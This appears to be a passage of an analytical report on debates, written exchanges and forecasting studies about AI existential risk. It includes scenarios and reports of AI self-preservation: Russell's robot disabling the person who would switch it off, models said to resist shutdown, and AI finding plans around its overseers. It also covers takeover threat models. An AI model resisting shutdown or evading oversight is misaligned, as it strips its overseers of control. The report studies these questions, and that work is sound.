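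Mitchell said that AI systems had no desires or agency of their own, and that people project these onto anything that talks. Her best example was a story in The New York Times that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to him. She had looked into the story and said that the model couldn't use the web or hire anyone, and that a person had typed everything in and suggested using a hired worker.

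Mitchell's correction was a good one, and it showed how much human help a story about AI can leave out. But it no longer holds up well as a general claim about agency, since models have now broken into real companies' systems during tests. Her other main argument has held up better. She said complex societies are resilient as well as fragile, because institutions and technologies form layers that protect people from sudden shocks. An opponent has to show how a catastrophe would get through those layers, and neither Tegmark nor Bengio spent much time on that before the debate.

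### Four questions under one motion

Some supporters of the motion complained afterwards that all four debaters had kept changing the subject. The complaint had some merit, because the debaters were answering at least four different questions.

The motion didn't specify whether to count the work people will do to prevent a disaster. LeCun thought there was no existential threat because engineers would make AI safe, while Tegmark and Bengio thought people had to admit the threat for that to happen. The two sides may have agreed about how dangerous AI would be without any safety work.

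The motion also didn't specify a date. Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI could come within a few years or a couple of decades. LeCun thought human-level AI might also come that soon, but not from chatbots. Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. The speakers therefore spent much of the evening debating how far current methods could go, although a danger 60 years away can still be existential.

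The debaters also moved from arguing about whether the threat exists to arguing about what governments should do. Tegmark wanted a pause, and LeCun wanted developers to publish their models openly. A person can believe the threat is real and still oppose a pause, perhaps because they think it would be impossible to enforce. An argument against a pause is therefore no reason to reject the motion.

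Mitchell argued, like Lazar and colleagues, that talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Bengio has since written that people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe for this reason. He replied that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of campaigns against child labour. His comparison is fair as far as the motion goes, because a risk can be real even if discussing it distracts from other harms. It is less convincing for newspapers and legislatures, which have limited time. But how much of a distraction talk of extinction is depends on how large the risk is, which the four speakers were debating.

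LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. He expected machines to reach human-level intelligence and was confident that people could control them, while she thought such machines were too far off to worry about. A listener could reject the motion by accepting either argument, so Tegmark and Bengio had to rebut both. Using both arguments is legitimate in a debate, but a listener might think they support each other when they partly undermine each other.

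### Who had to prove what

Tim Scarfe and David Foster thought Mitchell had the better case. In their commentary for the podcast MLST, they agreed with her that scenarios of malevolent or misguided superintelligence were speculation. They criticised Tegmark for giving no credible mechanism for extinction and Bengio for assuming that machines would develop a desire to preserve themselves. They also criticised LeCun for making claims that were too broad and for saying little about the actual limits of current systems, which they thought a sceptic should be able to describe in detail.

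Their complaint about mechanism is strong, because an audience new to these ideas can't judge "it would outsmart us" without at least one detailed scenario. Their demand for evidence from existing systems is weaker, because the motion was about what AI research could lead to. Some of that evidence has also appeared since 2023, when they could say there was no sign of systems acquiring dangerous desires. By 2026, Anthropic was warning investors that its models might resist shutdown.

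Bengio drew nearly the opposite lesson from a year of such debates. He wrote that many arguments for not worrying were intuitions held by people who felt certain but offered no convincing reasoning. He noticed that opponents often talked as if AI would stay at its present level, and that they argued about whether machines have "true" intelligence or consciousness, when the danger depends on what machines can do and what their goals are. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

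Scarfe and Foster say that extraordinary claims of danger need extraordinary evidence, while Bengio says that extraordinary claims of safety do. This may be the deepest disagreement of the evening, though it wasn't part of the motion. Neither rule is obviously right. Regulators make drug companies prove a product is safe before selling it, but most software companies can sell first and answer complaints later. Unless a debate settles which rule applies, both sides can truthfully say that the other failed to prove its case.

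### Doom Debates

Liron Shapira started the online programme Doom Debates in the summer of 2024, and two years later he was publishing several episodes a week. In a review of the show's progress, Shapira (2026) said it aimed to help millions of people see that unaligned superintelligence is an imminent danger, and to raise the quality of the discussion. He said society lacked a sense of danger "almost to the point where I'd wanna fearmonger a little bit".

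The host is open about wanting viewers to be more afraid, to his credit, but this aim can conflict with good discussion. It gives him a reason to stop an exchange when his side is ahead. He also counts it as a success that the streamer Destiny raised his p(doom) after appearing, whereas a host who wanted only good discussion would be just as pleased with a guest who lowered his.

The show can still bring out a disagreement in under a minute, as it did when Shapira asked Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, whether people should go to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Miles asked in return whether everyone who understands the danger should stay away from where decisions are made. Shapira wanted to lobby for a ban instead, and Miles said people couldn't rely on that alone. Both fear AI, but they disagreed about how likely a ban was.

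Shapira brought together Tegmark and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to debate banning superintelligence. He billed the debate as "90% vs. 0.01%", after their p(doom) figures. A gap that large attracts viewers, but it should also make them suspicious, because the two figures, like other p(doom) figures, may not describe the same thing. If Tegmark's figure assumes a race without regulation and Ball's assumes that institutions respond, those assumptions could explain much of the gap. A host should ask both men for the same forecast before asking why they differ.

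Shapira (2026) tried a faster format on 6 June 2026 at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. He sat in the middle and defended three claims in turn: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that developers won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. Anyone could line up to challenge him, and the next challenger took over when half the audience had raised flags.

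The first challenger, Igor, argued that training such a system might need more electrical power than there is on Earth. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts, so it must be possible to build far more efficient systems. Igor asked how soon, and said he didn't expect it before 2032. Shapira said 2032 counted as soon. The flags went up after less than three minutes, just as it became clear that the two hardly disagreed about the date.

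The exchange with the second challenger lasted about two minutes. He suggested that warnings like Shapira's might slow AI down by making researchers more careful. Shapira answered that humanity is "generally insane", which the published episode used as a laugh line in its opening. The answer didn't address the suggestion, because some researchers do change what they work on after hearing such warnings, and it would help to know how many.

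The first two challengers argued against Shapira's claim without knowing its deadline. Only the third asked what "godlike" and "soon" meant. Shapira said that soon could mean within ten years, and that he would still call 2050 "pretty soon".

The format prevents long speeches and lets ordinary listeners ask questions that experts forget to ask. But the audience can remove a challenger for being slow as easily as for being wrong. Shapira also had practice and continuity that no challenger had. Igor introduced his case as a "steelman", the strongest version of a view one may not hold, so Shapira may have been arguing with someone who agreed with him.

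Hosts of debates and interviews seldom reveal who turned them down. To show how far Doom Debates had come, its producer, Ori Nagel, listed guests including the AI critic Gary Marcus, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt. Nobody on his list runs an AI developer, but Nagel didn't say whom he had invited, so the list doesn't show whether any chief executive refused. A host who wants to hold absent executives to account should publish the date of each invitation, the proposed motion and the reply, so that viewers can tell who refused and who was never invited.

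### What wins a debate

Researchers have studied what winners do differently, mostly in debates on subjects other than AI. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar, Ravi and colleagues (2016) studied 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, in which the side that gains more support between two audience votes wins. They identified the words typical of each side's opening statements and tracked them through the discussion. Winners tended to take up their opponents' points, while losers were more likely to keep promoting their own.

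*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp, Shugars and colleagues, 2017) examined whether content matters as well as style in 118 Oxford-style debates. A statistical model using only features of the speakers' language predicted the winner 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding the topics each side argued about raised accuracy to 74%, which suggests that content matters too.

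But the model doesn't measure whether an argument is true. It estimates an argument's strength from its association with winning, so a popular but false argument would count as strong. These studies also don't show that copying a winner's habits would make a loser win, since a side with a better case may find it easier to discuss the other side's points.

Engaging with the opponent is still good advice, because it also makes a debate more informative. Tegmark or Bengio could have opened with LeCun's turbojet example and replied that engineers made jets safe partly by studying crashes, which was possible because no crash killed everyone who could learn from it. The argument would then have been about whether people could survive the first serious failure of a superintelligent system, which is much closer to the real disagreement. LeCun could have opened with Bengio's point about self-preservation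 and explained how his own design would avoid that problem.

### What an organiser can do

An organiser's most important decision is the motion. Griffiths said he and his colleagues chose the word "existential" because it set a high bar. But "threat" lowers the bar, since even a small chance of extinction is a threat. A clumsier motion would have worked better, such as "If developers continue as they are, there is at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2060." Both sides should agree on what the words mean before tickets go on sale. Otherwise they may argue about different questions, as the four debaters in Toronto did.

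The choice of opponents matters nearly as much. Griffiths asked each guest beforehand which opposing argument deserved the most credit. Mitchell chose misuse by bad actors, the only scenario she found plausible, but she doubted that AI would give them a new kind of power. Bengio also feared misuse most, and he thought that machines smarter than people would give bad actors such power. An organiser who compared those answers could have put only those two on stage to debate whether AI adds anything new to what a malicious person can do. That would have been a better debate, and it would have prevented two teammates from defending incompatible positions.

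The moderator needs to know the subject well enough to notice when a speaker answers an easier question than the one asked, and should then repeat the original question. Otherwise, a confident speaker can avoid almost any question. Someone with strong views can moderate, but not while also arguing one side. Shapira could ask a sceptic to chair his own debates.

Equal speaking time favours whoever raises more objections, even though it looks fair. A moderator can fix this by allowing one objection at a time, giving the other side two minutes to answer, and letting the objector follow up once before anyone opens a new subject. This stops either side from winning by leaving the other with a pile of unanswered points, but the debate will cover less ground and some of the audience will find it slow.

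Fact-checkers need to know what to check, so organisers could ask speakers for their main factual claims a day ahead. A checker could easily have compared Mitchell's account of the CAPTCHA story with the original test report. Tegmark told Griffiths that AI systems "can, in nine hours, do one year's worth of research", without giving a source or making clear whether he meant existing systems. A checker could have asked him which systems he meant before he repeated the claim in front of a full hall.

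Some errors will still get through, so the organiser should publish timestamped corrections next to the recording and in the transcript, and let speakers correct themselves there too. Many more people may watch a clip than attended the debate, and without these corrections they won't know that a speaker later withdrew a claim.

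## Written exchanges and joint studies by opponents

An opponent who answers in writing can spend a week on a claim that took five seconds to make, looking up the source and quoting the other person's exact words. The reply also leaves a record that readers can compare with events years later. Written exchanges reach a smaller audience, since few people outside the field will read a book-length argument about AI, but the specialists who do read it catch more of the mistakes.

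Four written exchanges show what opponents have done with the extra time. In none of them did one side win the other over.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute now called MIRI, argued for weeks on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They disagreed about whether the first AI able to improve its own design could pull so far ahead, perhaps within days, that it or its makers would control the world.

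Yudkowsky thought that each improvement an AI made to itself could speed up the next, because an AI that rewrites its own way of thinking also gets better at the rewriting. Human engineers improve machines, but their own brains stay much the same. He pointed out that fairly modest changes in the brain separate people from chimpanzees.

Hanson replied that farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, but no single farm or factory town had taken over, because know-how leaked and people traded. He thought most progress came from many small improvements in many places, and he expected AI to progress the same way.

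Their underlying disagreement was about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had already tested on data. Yudkowsky thought those concepts assumed that the way inventors' minds work never changes, so they would fail exactly when people needed them. Neither changed his position, even though both knew Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates can't go on disagreeing.

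Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject live in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. By Hanson's count, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the swing may only reflect who stayed. Hanson gave the result little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such votes.

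The blog posts have been more useful than the vote because both men could go back to them. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself in a few days to play Go better than any human. Yudkowsky wrote that this favoured his side of the 2008 argument. Hanson answered that success at one game was weak evidence about general ability. The two had not agreed on a test that could settle the question.

### The Facebook thread of 2019

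LeCun had already argued that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, the point he made in Toronto, in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. He posted the article on Facebook on 26 September that year, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio joined the discussion in the comments. The transcript is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to survive and gain power.

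Russell offered a toy example in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off first, with probability *p*, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. A delivered coffee is worth 1, so the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is better however small *p* is, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

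LeCun replied that nobody competent would leave out the safeguards, just as nobody builds a car without brakes. In the example, that means adding a penalty, *c*, for harming the person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone if *c* is larger than *p*. This works if the designer has thought of that harm. Another commenter, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many such exceptions to write down. Zador argued that killing people would rarely be the best plan anyway, because humans would retaliate.

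LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell quoted the sentence back at him and argued that the company had stopped because it had given a system that reached billions of people the wrong objective, which LeCun had said only very stupid designers would do. This was the best moment in the thread, and it depended on having LeCun's exact words. LeCun's own reading, which is also fair, was that Facebook had noticed a problem and fixed it.

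Bengio, who moderated informally, thought the two sides differed mainly in how much assurance they wanted. He guessed that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not risk humanity's existence on the remaining 0.1%. Nobody in the debate had given a number.

Zador agreed that getting machines to share human values was an unsolved problem, and LeCun agreed that designing good objectives was hard, but both still thought the danger remote. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment by a researcher working on a mathematical theory of the subject, concluded that nobody had significantly changed their mind. The reviewer thought the participants should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given the objectives people are likely to build in. That criticism is right, because Russell's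 proof that the problem can occur is compatible with Zador's argument that it seldom would.

Written comments can also be nearly as hasty as speech. At one point LeCun couldn't tell whether Russell was answering him or Zador. Two weeks later, The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) brought the thread to a wider readership, opening with LeCun's joke that the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels".

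Bengio changed his position the most, but only after the thread. At the time he thought such machines were not imminent, but by 2023 he was debating against LeCun in Toronto. Nothing in the thread suggests that Russell's argument changed his mind.

### MIRI's conversations of 2021

In late 2021 MIRI began publishing long text conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who were more hopeful than he was, including Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Ajeya Cotra.

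Yudkowsky and Ngo debated whether people could safely use an AI clever enough to help solve alignment. Yudkowsky thought the same ability would make it both useful and dangerous, because a system that can search for plans that work on very hard problems can also find plans for getting around its overseers. Ngo thought AI might do a good deal of valuable research before it pursued large goals of its own.

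Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano was also about how sudden the change would be. Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years before it ever doubled in one, so people would see the transformation coming. He reasoned that when many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version first. Yudkowsky thought AI could become decisive before it showed up much in economic figures. Their disagreement rested on whether the smooth curves or the sudden jumps in history are the better guide to AI.

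Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a long time looking for something to bet on and found very little, because they expected similar things in the near future. They settled on one question, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability that the other man did. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, based on that question alone. This is modest evidence, but it is much more precise than any audience vote.

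Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave up his main position during the conversations. Christiano's warning of September 2026 brings him closer to Yudkowsky, but it came nearly five years later, after much new evidence about AI. Many readers probably learned of the arguments through Scott Alexander's summaries on Astral Codex Ten, which were far shorter than the originals.

### The joint statement of 2025

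AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own research and quickly becomes superintelligent, had argued with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan several times before the two teams wrote anything together. It lists three earlier debates between members of the teams and disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits. Kapoor and Narayanan had written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

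In July 2025 some of them attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who belonged to neither team, then wrote a first draft from his conversations with them, and the others rewrote it until each was satisfied it represented their views. Kapoor and his co-authors published the result on 12 November 2025.

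Besides their forecasts about benchmarks and everyday tasks, they agreed that alignment was unsolved, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and AI should not control critical systems on its own. They wanted independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they wanted governments to watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company.

Their deepest disagreement is about how "strong AGI" could arise. Both sides define it as a system that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. "AI 2027" argues that developers could build it by automating AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think a system would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit the pace. Few people in this debate have named a result that would prove them wrong, but Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that their view will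 have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

The other side's median dates for strong AGI also changed between April 2025, when "AI 2027" came out, and November. Daniel Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. The three attributed the change to events and a better forecasting model, not to their opponents.

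The statement is the most useful of the four exchanges for a legislator, who can act on the list of agreed points without deciding who is right about 2035. But opponents can agree on something false, and writing a joint text gives them some reason to leave out whatever they couldn't settle.

### An experiment in changing minds

The participants in all four exchanges had already taken public positions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried a more controlled approach.

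In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the forecasters hadn't spent enough time with the arguments or with people who could explain them well.

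Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues gave a smaller group both in an eight-week study in April and May 2023, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute summarised the study in March 2024 in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, and the journal Risk Analysis published a version by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

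| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11: nine superforecasters and two domain experts | 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well |
| How the researchers chose them | Forecast below 1% in 2022, with good reasons | Likely to forecast above 10%; many recommended by staff of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy |
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast before | 0.10% | 25% |
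| Median forecast after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The forecasts were for an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The researchers defined this strictly, as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years in which the population stays below a million or the economy stays below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after shifting some probability from such a catastrophe to an AI takeover.

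Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they also had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and asked specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere questions.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, a reason unrelated to their opponents' arguments. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' mean forecast fell slightly while their median rose, so the group showed no clear shift in either direction. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of these small changes came from the discussion.

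The strict definition doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within five years, and the median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

#### The cruxes they tested

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all events that might happen by 2030. The researchers collected quick forecasts on 33 and detailed ones on four. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened. Each cell in the table gives the concerned group's median first, then the sceptics'.

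| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
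| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages over 4% | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 25% / 0.1% |

The researchers estimated the figures in the last column instead of asking participants for them. Every figure is a group median, so a row won't add up the way one person's forecasts should.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these two figures must average to her current 20%. This is one of the better cruxes, yet by the researchers' measure, learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty.

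By the same arithmetic, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. So part of what looks like stubbornness follows from starting with such a low estimate.

The finding about self-copying AI was among the best cruxes for bringing the groups together. It would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. The median member of either group expected to learn nothing from faster economic growth, which people often argue about. Each group expected to learn a lot from whether people it respected changed their minds. This may be sensible, since trusted colleagues probably change their minds for a reason, but it also puts outsiders' arguments at a disadvantage.

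#### Why views hardly moved

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the idea that participants hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side had stated them. They also found that differing expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

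Expectations about the longer term explained much more. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances (30% and 40%) to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

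The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had often led to the extinction of other species. This explanation fits what participants wrote, but the researchers inferred it from the discussions and did not test it separately.

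The study is the best evidence available on whether patient argument changes minds about AI risk, but it included only 22 people, whom the researchers picked because they disagreed strongly. People in the middle might have moved more. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger rather than to theory, and AI models have since broken into real companies. Researchers should ask the same 22 people again to see whether those break-ins changed their views.

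In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected an AI to win the mathematics gold medal in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates were too late, and the superforecasters' error was twice as large as the experts'. This weakens the case for deferring to the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction, which is a very different question.

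### Do sceptical experts just need to read more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics, and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people can turn off if it misbehaves, while the other saw future AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. LeCun and Russell disagree along roughly the same lines.

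The tool group tended to know less about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Among people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

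The evidence is thin for Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with rejecting the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worried people may also be more likely to seek out the literature. The sceptics in the forecasting study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence, but still finished with a risk estimate of 0.12%.

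He also had each respondent read one of four short texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents liked Russell's best. Their concern rose slightly after reading, but too little to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. About one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the work.

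### Comparing the forms

Joint studies by opponents are hard work in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such studies. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project and thought the results were better. They seldom abandoned their original theory, but many understood in more detail when it holds. These replies probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because nobody who had given up partway replied and Tetlock, who also worked on the AI study, has long promoted it.

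Spoken arguments can get some of the same scrutiny as written ones if they are transcribed. *Why They Disagree*, for example, sorts the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitions, facts, causes and moral premises.

In the table, "no evidence" means no study or count described so far measures the point for arguments about AI risk. The entries on correction are judgements based on how each form works.

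| Form | Audience reached | Accuracy | Chance of correction | Cost | Known effect on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live debate | A hall, plus viewers of any recording | No evidence | Good, if the opponent knows the subject and has time | No evidence | Small swings in the votes of 2011 and 2023 |
| Talk | No evidence | No evidence | Poor | No evidence | No evidence |
| Interview | Often large, depending on the host | No evidence | Depends on what the host knows | No evidence | No evidence on AI; unanswered guests shifted views on vaccines |
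| Written exchange | Mostly specialists, unless others retell it | No evidence | Good, even years later | A two-day workshop and several drafts for the 2025 statement | Participants hardly moved; no evidence on readers |
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 participants; no evidence on readers | No evidence on AI; scholars in other fields rated their own results highly, according to Isch and colleagues | Very good, because opponents check the work as it proceeds | Median of 31 or 80 hours a person, plus staff | Medians moved from 25% to 20% and from 0.10% to 0.12%; no evidence on readers |

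## Wording the question and measuring whether an event changed minds

To find out whether a debate changed anyone's mind, organisers usually ask the audience to vote before and after it. But the result also depends on what people think the question means and on who votes the second time, and either can affect it more than the speakers do.

### How wording moves the answer

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and worded its question about extinction in several ways. Three of the versions went to different groups of respondents and produced these medians:

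| What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| The chance that they do so within 100 years | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through losing control of an AI system is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group that read about control gave a median twice as high, probably because mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year deadline made no difference to the median, so respondents either expected nearly all of the danger within a century or didn't think much about the date.

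Aaron Scher's claim that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance" of everyone dying fits the question worded about control. The median answer to the broader question was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the mean answer to the broader question as 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high figures. Campaigners who quote the mean and sceptics who quote the median are therefore both accurate.

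The answer format also affects the results. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when people answered in odds, with examples to guide them, instead of in percentages. People tend to enter whole numbers in an empty percentage box, so someone who means "hardly any chance" may write 1%, which is one in a hundred. Odds make it easy to write one in a million. But examples can also pull people's answers towards them, so the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to what people think. Many people probably have no settled estimate until someone asks for one.

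Preset answer ranges can also hide large disagreements. In Kestin and Soares's survey, the lowest range was "under 5%". At the Munk Debate, LeCun compared the risk from AI to the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Someone who accepted that figure for AI would choose the same range as someone who put the risk at 4%, which is four million times higher.

A question can also contain an assumption that people drop when they repeat the answer. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose a woman puts the risk at 70% if nobody intervenes and 5% if governments do, and thinks there is a 60% chance that they will. Her overall estimate is 31%, but her answer to the survey would be 70%.

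Even a careful listener can mistake which event a probability refers to. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) at first listed 10 to 50% as Bengio's estimate of the existential risk. Bengio replied under the post that the range was for superhuman AI. He had got it from a show of hands among a group of researchers at a workshop.

### Different reasons to vote for the Munk motion

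People could vote for the Munk motion, that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", while holding very different beliefs. For example:

- One voter thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction over the next two centuries, and counts any chance of extinction as a threat.
- Another expects AI to kill everyone by 2040.
- A third fears that AI will take away people's work and sense of purpose, which is "existential" in the everyday sense.
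- A fourth distrusts powerful new technologies and would have said much the same about gene editing.

The organiser's description of the event allowed for all of them. On its page for the *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), Munk Debates mentioned deepfakes, mass propaganda and the concentration of power in companies before loss of control of AI. One viewer complained that the speakers didn't explain what an existential risk was until partway through.

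This matters for the second vote, because a person can change their vote without changing their mind about AI. The voter who feared for people's jobs might learn during the debate that the motion was about extinction, decide that was far-fetched, and vote against it. She would be just as worried as before, but she would be counted as a convert to LeCun and Mitchell's side.

### What happened in the Munk vote

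Before the debate, the audience voted 67% to 33% for the motion. Support then fell by three points according to the Munk Debates results page, and by four according to Global Nerdy. A commenter on Von Wendt's post copied the official final vote of 64% to 36% and the organiser's description of a "4% gain", and suggested that rounding explained the mismatch.

Rounding can explain the discrepancy between three and four points. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the drop was 3.8 points, which rounds to four, even though the rounded shares of 67% and 64% are three points apart. Three points is the better figure to quote because the published shares and the organiser's own page both support it.

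It is less clear whose votes that figure represents. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organiser asked people to vote by email afterwards. Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many did. Those who voted by email could have talked to friends or read about the debate first. The recording shows a different result, 61% to 39%, which may be a partial count from before the system failed.

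The series has had trouble with its counts before. After a debate in November 2018, it announced that Steve Bannon had swung the audience towards his side. The next day it said there had been no net change and blamed a technical error.

#### Supporters who don't vote again

Attrition, the loss of people who vote the first time but not the second, can produce a swing by itself. Suppose 100 people vote 67 to 33 for a motion, and then 11 of the supporters don't vote again. Even if nobody changes their mind, support falls four points to 63% (56 of 89). Losing only eight supporters would reduce it to 64% (59 of 92), the figure recorded in Toronto.

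This can happen at any turnout. If 50% of the motion's opponents but only 44% of its supporters had answered the email, the result would also have been 64%. People on the side that seemed to be winning may have been more eager to reply.

Attrition can also hide a change. If more opponents than supporters ignored the email, the real change was larger than the measured one. Von Wendt counted the raised hands of the people visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie. They were a small part of the audience and may not have been typical, but the near tie is a reason not to assume that the real change was smaller than three points.

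#### Net change and changed minds

According to a news item that Munk Debates (2023) posted six days after the debate, "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. This is a mistake, because three points is the net change, meaning the share of people who turned against the motion minus the share who turned towards it. Even if everyone had voted twice, the same result could have come from 3 people in every hundred turning against the motion, or from 20 turning against it and 17 turning towards it, in which case 37 in every hundred would have changed sides.

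The side that starts with a majority has more people to lose. If one in ten people on each side had switched, the motion would have lost 6.7% of the audience and gained 3.3%, taking its support from 67% to 63.6%. That is the recorded result, so the drop could have happened even if both sides were equally persuasive. Before the debate, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds, so many may have had no firm view to start with.

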